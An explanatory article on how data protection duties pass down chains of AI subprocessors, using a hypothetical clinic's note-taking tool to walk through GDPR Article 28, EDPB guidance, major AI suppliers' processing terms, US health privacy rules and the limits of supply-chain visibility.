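# Accountability in chains of AI subprocessors and model providers

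## Who stands between a user and an AI model?

Most AI products reach their users through several companies. One trains the model, another runs it on servers rented from a third, and a fourth builds and sells the application. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in its title for these networks of organisations and the models and datasets they contribute. Its opening example, an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits, involves at least four organisations. One trains a general language model, the app's developer adapts it with further training, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data for that training.

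Those four made the product. A partly different set of companies handles what people type or say into it, because the text has to travel to wherever the model runs. Cursor sells an AI tool for programmers, and in June 2026 the list of suppliers on its *Security* page had 27 entries. Cursor marked nine of them as seeing customers' code. These included Amazon's cloud business, the model makers OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fireworks, which runs Cursor's own models for it. Cursor may send a request to OpenAI even when the programmer has picked an Anthropic model, for instance to get a summary.

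Each of these companies makes promises about the data or the model, mostly in contracts with whoever is directly above or below it in the chain. The customer at the top is usually a party to only one of those contracts. So when an application's maker promises that nobody will train on a customer's data, whether that promise is kept depends partly on agreements between companies the customer has never dealt with.

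### One request from a clinic

Suppose a clinic buys a meeting-notes tool and uses it for consultations. The product is invented, but every company in the example has real counterparts. A doctor records a ten-minute conversation with a patient, and a draft note then appears on the screen for the doctor to correct. By then, the patient's words have gone from the clinic to an application developer, and from there to an aggregator, an inference host and a cloud host. "Down the chain" means away from the clinic.

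The clinic chose to record the conversation and knows what the note is for. In data protection law that makes it the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Processing covers nearly anything done with data, from collecting it to deleting it. The closest official advice is NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, on tools that listen to a consultation and draft the record. NHS England, which leads the public health service in England, wants the health organisation to be the controller, to tell patients about the tool at the start of the appointment, and to check where recordings and notes are held at each stage. A clinic can check this fairly easily for the company it pays, but the stages after that are harder to check.

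The application developer receives the audio and whatever it needs to file the note under the right patient. Accurx supplies a tool of this kind to the NHS. Its *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Template*, a risk assessment that Accurx part-fills for its customers, lists the data it handles, including the patient's name, date of birth, gender and NHS number, the audio, the transcript and the finished letters and notes. Accurx deletes the audio once it has a transcript and keeps the rest for 30 days. After that it anonymises a very small fraction, the notes that clinicians edited heavily, and uses them for safety checks and never for training AI. A developer in this position is a processor, a company that processes personal data on a controller's behalf. Their contract, a data processing agreement (DPA), binds the processor to the controller's instructions and sets the terms on which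 it may bring in other companies.

This is the only contract the clinic signs. It has none with anyone further down.

The hypothetical developer has no model of its own. It transcribes the audio and sends the text to an aggregator, with an instruction to write it up as a clinical note. An aggregator, such as OpenRouter, accepts requests through one interface and routes them to many companies that run models. OpenRouter receives the whole prompt and the whole response. By default it stores only metadata, such as the length of the text and the time the answer took. It keeps content if the customer opts in (a customer who lets OpenRouter use the content gets a 1% discount), and it may keep content that its screening flags as possible child sexual abuse material. On "Safety Retention" endpoints, OpenRouter or the company running the model may keep any request in order to prevent abuse.

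Legally, the aggregator is a subprocessor, a company that a processor engages to do part of the processing. Its contract is with the developer. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Agreement* (2026) commits the company to a written agreement with each of its own subprocessors, with data protection duties "no less protective" in substance than those it owes its customer. This requirement that suppliers pass on to their own suppliers the duties they have accepted is usually called flow-down. In Europe it comes from Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The UK has its own version of the GDPR.

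Under that agreement, OpenRouter has no obligation to process sensitive data, including health information, unless the parties have expressly agreed to it. Until they do, the customer must keep such data out of the service. A developer on the standard terms would therefore breach its contract with OpenRouter as soon as it sent a patient's consultation, and the clinic could not tell this from its own contract. This example assumes that the hypothetical developer asked for the extra terms and got them.

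The inference host is the company that runs the model. It receives the same text the aggregator does, produces the note and sends it back. It could keep all of this text, but what it does keep depends on the settings. According to Fireworks AI's *Zero Data Retention*, prompts to open models stay in volatile memory while the host answers, or for several minutes longer if it caches them to speed up later requests, and the host logs only metadata. Zero data retention (ZDR) usually means this kind of promise not to store prompts and responses after answering. But Fireworks AI also offers a "Response API", which stores the full conversation for 30 days unless the request switches storage off. Together AI, another host, starts new customers with storage off, according to its *Privacy and security* page. A customer who turns storage on allows Together AI to use prompts and responses to improve its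 products. In the clinic's case, the host's customer is normally the aggregator, so these settings are two companies away from the clinic.

The host's main contract is with the aggregator, but it also has a more limited agreement with the developer. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) requires the customer, here the developer, to review and accept the terms of each "AI Model Provider" whose model it uses, and that term includes the companies running the models. The developer has therefore agreed to the host's terms, but the clinic, whose patients' words the host receives, has not.

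At the bottom of the chain, the cloud host rents out the machines, so anything the inference host writes to disk is stored on the cloud host's disks. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes itself as a processor when its customer is a controller and as a subprocessor when its customer is a processor, so for the clinic's data it would be a subprocessor some way down the chain. But AWS has subprocessors of its own, including outside companies, and promises to update its public list at least 30 days before it engages a new one. The chain also branches, because the companies higher up rent servers too. OpenRouter, for example, runs on Google's cloud and sends its logs to Datadog, a monitoring company.

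The model provider, the company that trained the model, is not part of this sequence if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the numbers ("weights") that training produced. The host runs its own downloaded copy without the provider's involvement. Together AI states that the author of such a model "has no access to your requests or API calls". The provider receives nothing from the clinic and no data processing agreement covers it, even though it shaped every sentence of the note.

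With a closed model, which its maker offers only as a service, the model provider often replaces the inference host and sees every prompt. Together AI runs most of its models itself but offers some as "passthrough", meaning it forwards the prompt to the upstream provider, which handles it under its own policy. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that also resells access to other companies' models, has a similar rule for the data it passes on. A developer who switches models on such a service may add a company to the chain.

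Many real products have fewer links than the clinic's. Accurx gives cloud service providers as its example of a sub-processor and doesn't mention an aggregator. Some smaller firms have longer chains. Twism, a small company, publishes a list called *AI Subprocessors* that includes an aggregator, an inference host and an image-generation service that "may rely on upstream image-model providers". Twism doesn't name those providers.

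### Who is really the controller?

The labels in these contracts can be wrong. OpenRouter and its customer agree in the DPA that the customer is the controller. That fits a business that uses the service for its own purposes, but the notes developer is OpenRouter's customer and only a processor for the clinic.

*Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), states that a contract does not necessarily settle whether an organisation is a controller or a processor. The role depends on who has genuine influence over the purposes and means of the processing, and it can differ from one activity to the next. A processor may choose hardware or security arrangements, but it may not make larger decisions, such as which kinds of data to collect or what to use them for.

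The ICO suggested that many arrangements the industry presents as controller and processor are really joint controllership, in which two organisations decide the purposes and means together and share responsibility. It reasoned that a business deploying a closed model often can't see or change the choices that determine how the model behaves, such as the training data, and so can't be the only one in control. The ICO presented this in a consultation as emerging thinking. NHS England also accepts that a supplier of note-taking tools may be a joint controller with the hospital if it determines a significant part of the means and purposes. The clinic should therefore not rely only on the DPA calling the developer a processor, because that description is accurate only while the developer acts as one.

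### Duties on training, disclosure and safety

The promises that run along the chain concern different things, and they can fail separately.

Contracts and official guidance can limit when AI suppliers may train models on customer data. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* bar it from training models on what business customers send in or get back. OpenRouter warns enterprise customers that some providers store inputs and outputs or train on them, and leaves it to the customer to opt out. Unauthorised training also conflicts with a supplier's legal role as a processor, which is to handle data on the customer's instructions. If a supplier adapts a model on a customer's instructions and then uses the customer's data to train its next general model, the ICO treats the later training as a new purpose outside those instructions. The supplier would need the customer's agreement and would become a controller.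 NHS England tells health organisations to make sure that the technology provider doesn't use patient data for anything beyond the patient's own care.

Some disclosure duties apply before anything goes wrong. The doctor tells the patient about the recording, and the developer tells the clinic which subprocessors it uses. OpenRouter gives 30 days' notice of a new subprocessor to customers who sign up for notifications, but the notice doesn't cover the companies that run the models. After a breach, whether on its own systems or at a subprocessor, OpenRouter must notify its customer within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. In the clinic's case that customer is the developer, and whether and when the clinic hears about the breach depends on a different contract.

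Safety duties cover how the model behaves and how people use it. They include testing, documentation and limits on use, and several of them start with the model provider. Anthropic, for example, requires its customers and their users to comply with its usage policy, so the developer has to pass Anthropic's restrictions on to the doctor. The clinic has duties too. NHS England holds the person using the tool responsible for the accuracy of what goes into the record, and expects the organisation to review how often the tool gets things wrong. With an open-weight model, safety duties don't follow the usual route, because the company that knows most about the model's training has no part in handling the request.

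### Why the chain has so many links

Hopkins and colleagues describe how single organisations once did everything in machine learning, from collecting data to testing the finished model, and how that work was later divided among several. Researchers began to share open datasets, because making one could mean labelling millions of examples. Then came ways to adapt an existing model to a new task, which avoided the expense of training from scratch. After 2022, general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT let businesses build a capable product on somebody else's model from the first day. Businesses accepted this dependence because most of them could not build such a model themselves.

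Cost and specialisation explain most of the clinic's chain. The notes developer knows about consultations and patient records, and would gain little from learning to run large models on scarce chips. An inference host does that for many customers, and has little need to own a data centre. Hopkins and colleagues regard this division of labour as a sign of a healthy industry, but warn that it blurs who is responsible for what.

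The aggregator's selling point is easy switching, so cost and specialisation don't fully explain its role. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which uses OpenRouter's traffic to study how fast models lose value, describes the buyers there as application developers who want to be able to leave, and notes that using several providers at once is common. That traffic excludes large enterprises with negotiated contracts, and the paper predicts that companies with validated integrations will switch more slowly. A firm selling to clinics would probably switch slowly too, so the invented developer may switch more readily than its real counterparts. Customers also switch for reasons other than price. In a survey for *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 28% of the 18 respondents, about five people, reported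 changing vendors over trust or compliance.

Switching hosts is easy with open-weight models because many companies offer the same one, but the copies vary in quality. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, measured six open models across competing hosts in three waves. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price did not reliably predict the quality of the answers or whether the service was up. One host's copy was nearly normal on knowledge questions but did very badly on problems that needed several steps of reasoning. A developer who tested the clinic's tool on one host therefore can't assume that the same model will perform as well on another.

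It may not notice the change, either. According to OpenRouter's *Provider routing* page, the service by default spreads requests for a model across several hosts and favours the cheaper ones, so the words of two patients seen on the same morning could go to different companies. The developer can prevent this, since OpenRouter lets customers exclude particular hosts or accept only those with a given data policy. If the developer keeps the default, the companies handling the clinic's data can change between appointments without anyone signing a new contract.

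## How does a data processing agreement pass duties down the chain?

The clinic has only one contract, with the developer of its notes tool. Under Article 28 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), the duties in that contract should pass down to the aggregator, the inference host and the cloud host.

### Article 28, paragraph by paragraph

Under Article 28(1) of the GDPR, the clinic may use only processors that provide "sufficient guarantees" that they will handle the data as the regulation requires. A guarantee here means evidence of competence, such as a certificate or an audit report, rather than a promise to pay.

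Under Article 28(2), the developer needs the clinic's written authorisation before it brings in a subprocessor. Specific authorisation covers one named company. General authorisation lets the developer choose subprocessors, but the developer must tell the clinic about every planned addition or replacement so that the clinic can object. Article 28(2) does not settle what happens after an objection, and suppliers have set their own terms for this.

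Article 28(3) sets the contents of the contract. It must describe the processing: what it is for, how long it lasts, which types of data it involves and whose data they are. It must also commit the developer to eight things:

- (a) to process the data only on the clinic's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise (a processor that starts deciding for itself what the data are for becomes a controller);
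- (b) to bind everyone who handles the data to confidentiality;
- (c) to keep the data secure;
- (d) to follow the rules on engaging other processors;
- (e) to help the clinic answer patients who exercise their rights, for instance by asking for a copy of their data;
- (f) to help the clinic with its own duties on security, breaches and risk assessments;
- (g) to delete or return the data when the service ends, whichever the clinic prefers;
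- (h) to give the clinic the information it needs to show compliance, and to allow audits and inspections.

Point (d) extends the contract beyond its two parties, because it commits the developer to Article 28(4). Whenever a processor engages another, it must impose on it "the same data protection obligations" that it owes the controller. If the new company fails to meet them, the first processor remains "fully liable" to the controller. The developer can't answer a complaint from the clinic by blaming the aggregator. (Patients' own claims for compensation fall under Article 82.)

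The GDPR's definition of a processor includes a processor's processor, so the same rule applies when the aggregator engages the host, and again when the host rents servers. The rule passes on only data protection duties, so if the developer promises the clinic a model of a certain quality, Article 28 does not oblige the host to supply one.

### What the clinic must know, and what it need not read

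In July 2024 the Danish data protection regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how much of this a controller has to check for itself. The EDPB is the body in which Europe's national regulators agree on how to interpret the GDPR, and it answered that October in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024). The opinion guides regulators in the EU and a few neighbouring countries, so it would cover the clinic if it were in Dublin but not if it were in Leeds, although the UK's Article 28 is almost the same. From here on, we assume the clinic is in Dublin.

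Under paragraphs 31 and 32, the clinic should have the identity of every processor and subprocessor "readily available at all times", however deep in the chain and whatever the risk. This includes a name, an address, a contact person and a description of the work (paragraph 22). The developer should supply this information without being asked and keep it up to date. The EDPB bases this partly on a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice against the Austrian postal service, which established that people can normally demand the actual names of those who have received their data. If a patient asked the clinic for these names, the answer would have to include the inference host.

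The clinic needs to know more than the names of the companies in the chain. Under paragraph 39, the chain should contain only companies that provide sufficient guarantees, and outsourcing should leave patients no worse protected than if the clinic did the work itself. The clinic must verify the guarantees whatever the risk, but it can check less closely when the risk is low (paragraphs 47 and 48) and should check more closely when the risk is high (paragraph 60). Health data call for the closer check. The clinic may start from what the developer tells it, and should ask for more if that looks incomplete or wrong. The clinic makes the final decision on each subprocessor and is responsible for it (paragraph 58).

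According to the EDPB, a controller such as the clinic does not have to ask systematically for subprocessing contracts to check that the duties have been passed down the chain (paragraph 69). It should decide case by case whether to ask, and sample some contracts as part of its audits. It should also ask when it has grounds for doubt, for example after a breach at a subprocessor or if a supplier's public template falls short of Article 28 (paragraph 70). The developer must hand over its subprocessing contracts on request.

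So the clinic is responsible for contracts it doesn't have to read. Under paragraph 68, whether it asked to see them doesn't settle its responsibility. In paragraph 71, the EDPB accepts that a controller may be unable to judge a subprocessor's guarantees without reading the contract.

These positions are consistent in law. The clinic has to be able to show that the chain is sound, and it can use contracts, questionnaires, certificates and audit reports to do that. Reading the contracts isn't enough, because a clause can't prove that anyone follows it, a limit also recognised in paragraph 71. But the clinic has to choose how much to check while knowing little about the companies, and it may learn that it checked too little only after something has gone wrong.

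Ruth Boardman, a partner at the law firm Bird & Bird, doubted in an analysis for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that most controllers could even keep the list of names. Boardman thought this would take automated online portals, which were "likely completely out of reach" for small and medium-sized firms, which often depend on software suppliers with long chains of their own. Boardman expected controllers to rely heavily on the main supplier's due diligence for the checks. The clinic would probably do the same, so its main evidence that the aggregator was a good choice would come from the company that chose it.

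### The Commission's ready-made clauses

The clinic and the developer can write their own agreement or use the European Commission's standard contractual clauses. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915* (2021) contains these clauses, which satisfy Article 28(3) and (4). The parties fill in annexes about the data, security measures and subprocessors, but they may not change the clauses, which override any conflicting term in their other agreements.

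Clause 7.7, on subprocessors, offers a choice between specific and general authorisation, with a blank for the notice period. The developer must impose "in substance" the same duties on the aggregator and tell the clinic if the aggregator fails to meet any of them. It must give the clinic a copy of the subcontract on request, but may black out business secrets.

Clause 7.7(e) covers cases where the developer can no longer meet its liability to the clinic. If the developer goes bankrupt, patients' transcripts may still be on the systems of the aggregator, which has no contract with the clinic. The developer's contract with the aggregator must therefore include a third-party beneficiary clause, which the clinic can enforce without being a party to the contract. If the developer has disappeared, ceased to exist in law or become insolvent, the clinic can end that contract itself and order the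 aggregator to erase or return the data.

The right doesn't help against a developer that is solvent but uncooperative, or against an aggregator that breaks its contract while the developer is still in business. It also gets weaker further down the chain. Companies commonly use a separate set of clauses, Implementing Decision 2021/914, to send data from the EU to countries whose data protection the Commission has not recognised as adequate. In the module for transfers from one processor to another, the right to bypass a vanished company belongs to the "data exporter", the company that sent the data abroad. If the developer sends the transcripts to an American aggregator and the aggregator goes bankrupt, the developer can instruct the inference host, but the clinic can't. If the developer has gone bankrupt too, the clinic has no right of its own under these clauses to make the host erase anything.

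The transfer clauses give the clinic more in other ways. They require the aggregator to notify the clinic directly of new subprocessors, answer its enquiries and send it a copy of the contract with the host on request. The developer still carries out audits on the clinic's instructions and passes on the results.

### Three suppliers' terms

Large suppliers publish their own data processing agreements and expect customers to accept them. OpenAI's takes effect when the customer clicks "I agree", accepts an order form or uses the service. If the developer replaced the open model with a closed one bought directly from the company that offers it, the developer might be subject to OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in force since January 2026, to Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* or, on Google's cloud, to Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*. All three rely on general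 authorisation for new subprocessors.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on subprocessors | "Comparable" to its own | "Substantially as protective" as its own, so far as they apply to the subprocessor's service | Those in the addendum, where the law requires this |
| Notice of a new subprocessor | Blog post, message in the service or other reasonable means; email if the customer subscribes | "Reasonable notice" before the subprocessor gets access to personal data | At least 30 days before it starts, with its name, location and activities |
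| Time to object | 30 days | 15 days, after which silence counts as consent | 90 days |
| After an objection | OpenAI looks for alternatives; if 30 days pass without a solution, either side may terminate | The parties look for a solution in good faith; no stated outcome if they fail | The customer objects by terminating |
| Audit by the customer | At most once a year, at the customer's expense; a summary of audit reports may replace it where the law allows | At the customer's expense, at most once in 12 months unless there are signs of non-compliance or a regulator requires it | Where the law requires it; Google may charge a fee and reject an unsuitable auditor |

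Google gives the clearest notice. OpenAI sets no minimum time between announcing a subprocessor and using it, and a customer who has not subscribed to its emails may have to learn of the change from a blog post. This appears to conflict with the EDPB's position that a processor must actively flag such changes to the controller. Anthropic's audit terms are closest to the Commission's clauses, which let the controller audit at reasonable intervals or whenever there are signs of non-compliance. OpenAI limits audits to one a year, with no exception for such signs. However, OpenAI also promises in its addendum to provide the cooperation that data protection law requires, and a customer could argue that this includes a second audit.

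All three accept liability for what their subprocessors do, but OpenAI and Anthropic make that liability subject to the general limit in their main contracts.

Another difference from the Commission's model concerns its optional "docking clause", which lets another company join an existing agreement if all the parties consent. This clause could make an inference host a direct party to the clinic's contract. The transfer clauses also have one, but Anthropic switches it off in its standard terms, and OpenAI does so for UK data.

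### What an objection achieves

The EDPB treats the choice of each subprocessor as the controller's decision, but under Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, the customer can mostly decide only whether to stay. Google's customers object by ending the agreement. OpenAI's terms let either party terminate, so a developer that objects may lose a service it wanted to keep, though it gets a refund of whatever it has prepaid for the remaining period. Anthropic's addendum includes neither a veto nor an express right to leave, so if talks over an objection fail, the developer has to look in its main contract for a right to terminate.

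None of the three promises to keep the new subprocessor away from the data during the dispute. Google lets a subprocessor start work 30 days after the notice but gives customers 90 days to object, so the subprocessor may have been handling the data for two months before the deadline passes.

The earlier version of OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) listed what could happen after a customer objected to a new subprocessor. OpenAI could take the corrective steps the customer had asked for and then proceed, or the customer could give up the affected feature or stop sending data for processing that involved the subprocessor. The current version replaces the list with "commercially reasonable alternatives or solutions". OpenAI may still offer all of the earlier options, but a customer can no longer point to them in the contract.

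A supplier with many thousands of customers can't run a different set of subcontractors for each of them, so a true veto would let one customer decide for all the others. One way around this is to make the disputed part removable. BRYTER's *Addendum Claude*, for example, covers the use of Anthropic's models in BRYTER's product BEAMON AI. A customer who objects to Anthropic as a subprocessor can't end the main contract on that ground, but BRYTER switches the Claude models off and the customer carries on with whatever other models the product offers. Whether this is better or worse than a bare right to leave depends on whether the other models are good enough.

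A right to leave is much less useful to a clinic whose staff have learned one tool and connected it to their patient records than to a developer that can switch suppliers easily.

The deadlines for objecting can also differ from one contract to the next. Suppose the developer has promised the clinic 30 days to object to any new subprocessor. Anthropic announces one, the developer forwards the notice the same day, and the clinic objects on day 25. Anthropic has treated the developer as consenting since day 15. The developer could have objected early as a precaution, but Anthropic accepts only objections based on reasonable privacy or security concerns, and the clinic had not yet raised any. Under general authorisation, a customer that does not object in time is treated as consenting, whereas under specific authorisation the EDPB treats an unanswered request as a refusal.

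### The clinic's terms, link by link

In the longer chain, the clinic is at the top, and below it are the developer, an open model, an aggregator, an inference host and a cloud host. Under the clinic's agreement with the developer, the developer may use the transcripts only to produce the note, must give health data extra protection, as the Commission's clauses require, and must delete all the data within 30 days of the contract's end. The clinic may inspect whenever there are signs of a problem.

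The developer should obtain the same four terms from the aggregator. Suppose it accepts the aggregator's standard agreement instead, and that agreement has no 30-day limit. OpenRouter, for example, promises terms "no less protective" than those in its contract with its customer, the developer, regardless of what the clinic's contract requires. The host's terms can then also omit the 30-day limit without the aggregator breaking its promise. The developer has broken Article 28(4), but the clinic won't find out unless it asks to see the contract.

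Loose wording can weaken the terms further at each step. The EDPB reads "the same" in Article 28(4) as requiring obligations that are the same in substance, not necessarily in wording. "Equivalent" and "comparable" are vaguer, so a supplier can argue that a somewhat weaker duty qualifies. "No less protective" sounds stricter, but a supplier may apply it to the contract as a whole and offset fewer inspections with better encryption. Anthropic's "substantially as protective" standard passes duties down only as far as they apply to the subprocessor's service, and Anthropic makes the first judgment of how far that is.

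The right to inspect could weaken at each step down the chain. The clinic can inspect the developer whenever there are signs of trouble. The developer might accept one audit of the aggregator a year, at the developer's own expense. The aggregator might accept an auditor's report from the host, and the host a summary of such a report from the cloud company. Each company's lawyers could defend their own terms as comparable to those one step up, even though the last contract would provide a summary of an audit report instead of an inspection.

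If the cloud host rents from Google and has written the clinic's transcripts to disk there, the developer's 30-day deletion promise depends on Google deleting them much faster than it has to. The host's data may stay for a recovery period of up to 30 days after the contract ends, and Google then has up to 180 days to delete them, for a total of up to 210 days. Deleting the transcripts earlier would not solve the problem, because Google also allows itself up to 180 days for deletions during the contract.

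Google also requires a customer that is itself a processor to warrant that "the relevant controller" has authorised Google and Google's subprocessors. In this chain, the host gives that warranty on behalf of a clinic it does not know of. The host relies on the aggregator, which relies on the developer. If the clinic wrote to Google, Google would tell it to contact the host, which is Google's customer.

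Health data can also lose its extra protection when the contract misdescribes it. Article 28(3) requires the contract to state the types of data, and standard contracts often describe something less sensitive than a medical consultation. The developer already had to negotiate past OpenRouter's exclusion of sensitive data. It would meet the same obstacle with a closed model. Anthropic's standard schedule lists "None" under special categories, the GDPR's term for sensitive data such as health records. OpenAI's schedule for transfers is written on the assumption that nobody intends to send sensitive data, though users may include some unexpectedly. A developer needs to have such a schedule changed before it sends transcripts, or its contract won't describe the data it is sending.

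In all these cases the developer owes the clinic the full terms and is liable for everyone below it, but it can claim from the aggregator only what the aggregator promised, so it bears the difference. A cautious developer would therefore start with the cloud company's terms, work upwards, and offer the clinic 210 days instead of 30. Every contract would then match because the clinic would have the weakest terms too.

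### Rules in the United States

American health privacy law relies more on the regulator than the GDPR does. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a clinic is a "covered entity" and a company that handles patient records for it is a "business associate". Since a 2013 federal rule, a subcontractor that creates, receives, maintains or transmits those records for a business associate is also a business associate, however far down the chain it is. Each must sign a contract with the company above it that accepts the same restrictions, and the clinic needs a contract only with the first. Article 28 of the GDPR works similarly. The federal health department can also penalise even a distant subcontractor directly for breaking HIPAA's security rules, regardless of its contract terms. GDPR processors have direct legal duties too, so the larger difference is that HIPAA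 gives the clinic no right to approve subcontractors or object to them, and does not require it to know their names.

State privacy laws are closer to the European model. *Companies May Be Responsible for the Use of AI*, by the law firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, summarises two. In Colorado, a processor may engage a subcontractor only under a written contract and after giving the controller an opportunity to object, and no contract can relieve either the processor or the controller of its legal liability. In California, a business's contract with a service provider must name the specific purposes of the processing and ban the provider from selling the data or using it for anything else. Since January 2026 the provider must also help the business with its cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, and from January 2027 with its duties on automated decision-making.

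AI suppliers have written such terms into their standard agreements. Both OpenAI and Anthropic promise, with exceptions the law allows, not to combine one customer's personal data with data from other sources. OpenAI's American terms also include a flow-down clause, more precisely worded than those used elsewhere, for data that OpenAI has de-identified at a customer's request. Before sharing such data with anyone, including a subprocessor, OpenAI must bind the recipient to three commitments: to take reasonable measures against re-identification, to commit publicly to keeping the data de-identified, and to bind every further recipient to the same three commitments. Because the wording is fixed and includes the duty to pass it on, a company four links down the chain would have to accept the same terms as OpenAI.

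## Can a customer find out who is in the chain?

The developer should tell the clinic the name of every company in the chain, but the developer may know little about companies more than a step or two away from it.

### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see who does what. A company can generally identify the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but it may know nothing about the connections after that. How far a company can see depends on the company and the chain.

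Companies at the far end of the chain know just as little about the customer. The inference host could guess from the text that a doctor and a patient are talking, but not which clinic they are in. Cobbe and colleagues treat accountability as a relationship in which one party explains its actions to another that can impose consequences. A host that doesn't know the clinic exists doesn't know that it may owe the clinic an explanation, so it may not keep the records it would need to give one.

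The horizon also hinders risk assessments, which require knowing both how a company built a model and how people use it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many chains nobody knows enough about both, and that risk management is arguably the wrong approach to regulating them. Their conclusion goes too far for some risks. The clinic can count errors by comparing notes with recordings, without knowing anything about the model's training. But it has no comparable test for whether a company three steps away has kept the transcript, because keeping a copy doesn't change the note.

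Part of the difficulty comes from the way engineers divide up their work. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers consistently acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but almost always thought dealing with it was somebody else's job. Widder and Nafus connect this with modularity, which means splitting software into self-contained parts so that a programmer can use one without knowing how it works inside. One participant built translation demos from ready-made components. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying framework, which others had written, and he thought the final responsibility lay with the client who put a service into use.

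Another participant had to fill in a privacy questionnaire and struggled with the questions about secure storage, because the IT department dealt with that. The clinic may rely on such questionnaires to check its suppliers, but the person answering may not know what other departments in their own company do, let alone what companies further down the chain do.

The interviews predate most of today's products built on general-purpose models, and they concerned harm in general rather than subprocessors. There were also exceptions. A firm that made virtual-reality software vetted its customers, and its technical lead said that someone from the team had met most of them in person, but that this "doesn't scale".

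Companies that know more about the chain may still have reasons not to share what they know. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that knowledge of risks stays with individual companies in the chain, most likely for commercial confidentiality, and so never reaches the user. Suppliers and officials interviewed for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of the forms on which suppliers describe their AI products to public buyers, were concerned about the risks of disclosure. Chains also have few standards for record-keeping, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), so it is hard to trace where something failed and easy for each company to blame another.

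### The clinic's chain as a graph

Hopkins and colleagues give a more exact account of what a company can't see. They model an AI supply chain as a directed graph, where each node is a model or a dataset and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second was built from the first. A node's "parents" are the components that feed into it directly, and its "ancestors" include the parents' parents and so on. They leave computing power for later work.

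Each node in the drawing is a company, because the clinic's question is about companies, and each arrow runs from a supplier to its customer. The patients' words travel in the opposite direction, from customer to supplier, but never reach the model provider. The drawing leaves out the developer's own servers and assumes that the aggregator and the inference host rent from the same cloud company.

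```
model provider --> inference host --> aggregator --> developer --> clinic
                         ^                 ^
                         +-- cloud host ---+
```

Hopkins and colleagues suppose that a node knows its ancestors up to *m* steps ("hops") away, and the arrows between them. They define "hidden interactions" as those between ancestors more than *m* hops away. If *m* is 2, the clinic sees the developer and the aggregator, but not the inference host, the cloud host, or the arrow between them. That arrow matters because a single failure at the cloud host would stop both the aggregator and the inference host. If the developer arranged a backup inference host, it could unknowingly pick one that rents from the same cloud company.

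In practice, the number of hops is only a rough guide to what the clinic can learn:

| Company | Hops from the clinic | What the clinic can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | Its name, contract and contact person |
| Aggregator | 2 | Its name, if the developer lists it |
| Inference host | 3 | Perhaps a set of candidates, since the aggregator may choose a different host for each request |
| Cloud host | 3 | Its name as a supplier to the aggregator, if the aggregator publishes a list, but not its link to the inference host |
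| Model provider | 4 | Its name, if the developer discloses which model it uses |

The model provider is the most distant company in the chain, but it may be the easiest to identify after the developer because software makers often advertise which model they use. The inference host, which receives every word of the consultation, is harder to identify. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a chain can differ each time it runs, so its full structure may be clear only afterwards. A supplier can also reroute requests without telling anyone, and no list would show that.

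A customer can know a company's name without knowing what it adds. Many companies put a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, ahead of the user's text. *Position is Power* (2025) describes how each organisation in a chain can add its own system prompt without seeing the others, though all of them shape the answer. If the clinic's notes began leaving out patients' remarks about cost, the developer could check its own prompt and find nothing wrong.

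What the clinic hears about distant companies also reaches it second-hand. Hopkins and colleagues studied how information degrades on the way, using the example of a hiring tool whose maker must explain its decisions. The maker can't examine the models it buys in, so it combines an explanation of its own model with the explanations its suppliers pass on. An explanation here is an estimate of how much a small change in the applicant's data would change the result, and every estimate contains some error. For *d* models in a line, Hopkins and colleagues proved that the expected squared error at the end satisfies

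error at the end ≤ a^(d−1) × error at the start + b × (1 + a + a² + … + a^(d−2))

The constants *a* and *b* depend partly on how much error each company adds. If *a* is greater than 1, the limit on the error grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and the error can reach this limit. In simulations with small neural networks, the passed-on explanations drifted further from the true ones as chains grew longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. An applicant who followed a passed-on explanation would have had to change more to reverse a rejection.

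The theorem covers numerical explanations and doesn't directly apply to a description of somebody's security measures. But the clinic is in a similar position, since it can't check the original itself.

### What suppliers disclose

The most widely reported figure on disclosure comes from DataGrail, which sells privacy software. Its *Data Privacy Trends 2026* (2026) reports that, in a review of 2,400 leading business systems, 63.6% of AI vendors did not disclose their subprocessors in legal documentation. According to VentureBeat (2026), DataGrail's researchers compared each vendor's data processing agreement with its product documentation, code on GitHub, marketing and connections to other companies' software.

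It is less clear exactly what the researchers counted. VentureBeat reports the 63.6% as the share of vendors "that prominently advertise AI capabilities" and name no third-party AI subprocessor. But DataGrail's chief executive, Daniel Barber, illustrated the kind of gap the researchers looked for with an agreement that named OpenAI and omitted three other AI suppliers shown in the product documentation. Dinzeo (2026), in *Research finds 'shadow AI' in vendor software poses growing privacy risk*, similarly reports a failure to disclose "additional" subprocessors. If the 63.6% includes partial omissions, a customer who finds one AI company on a supplier's list cannot take that as a sign that the list is complete.

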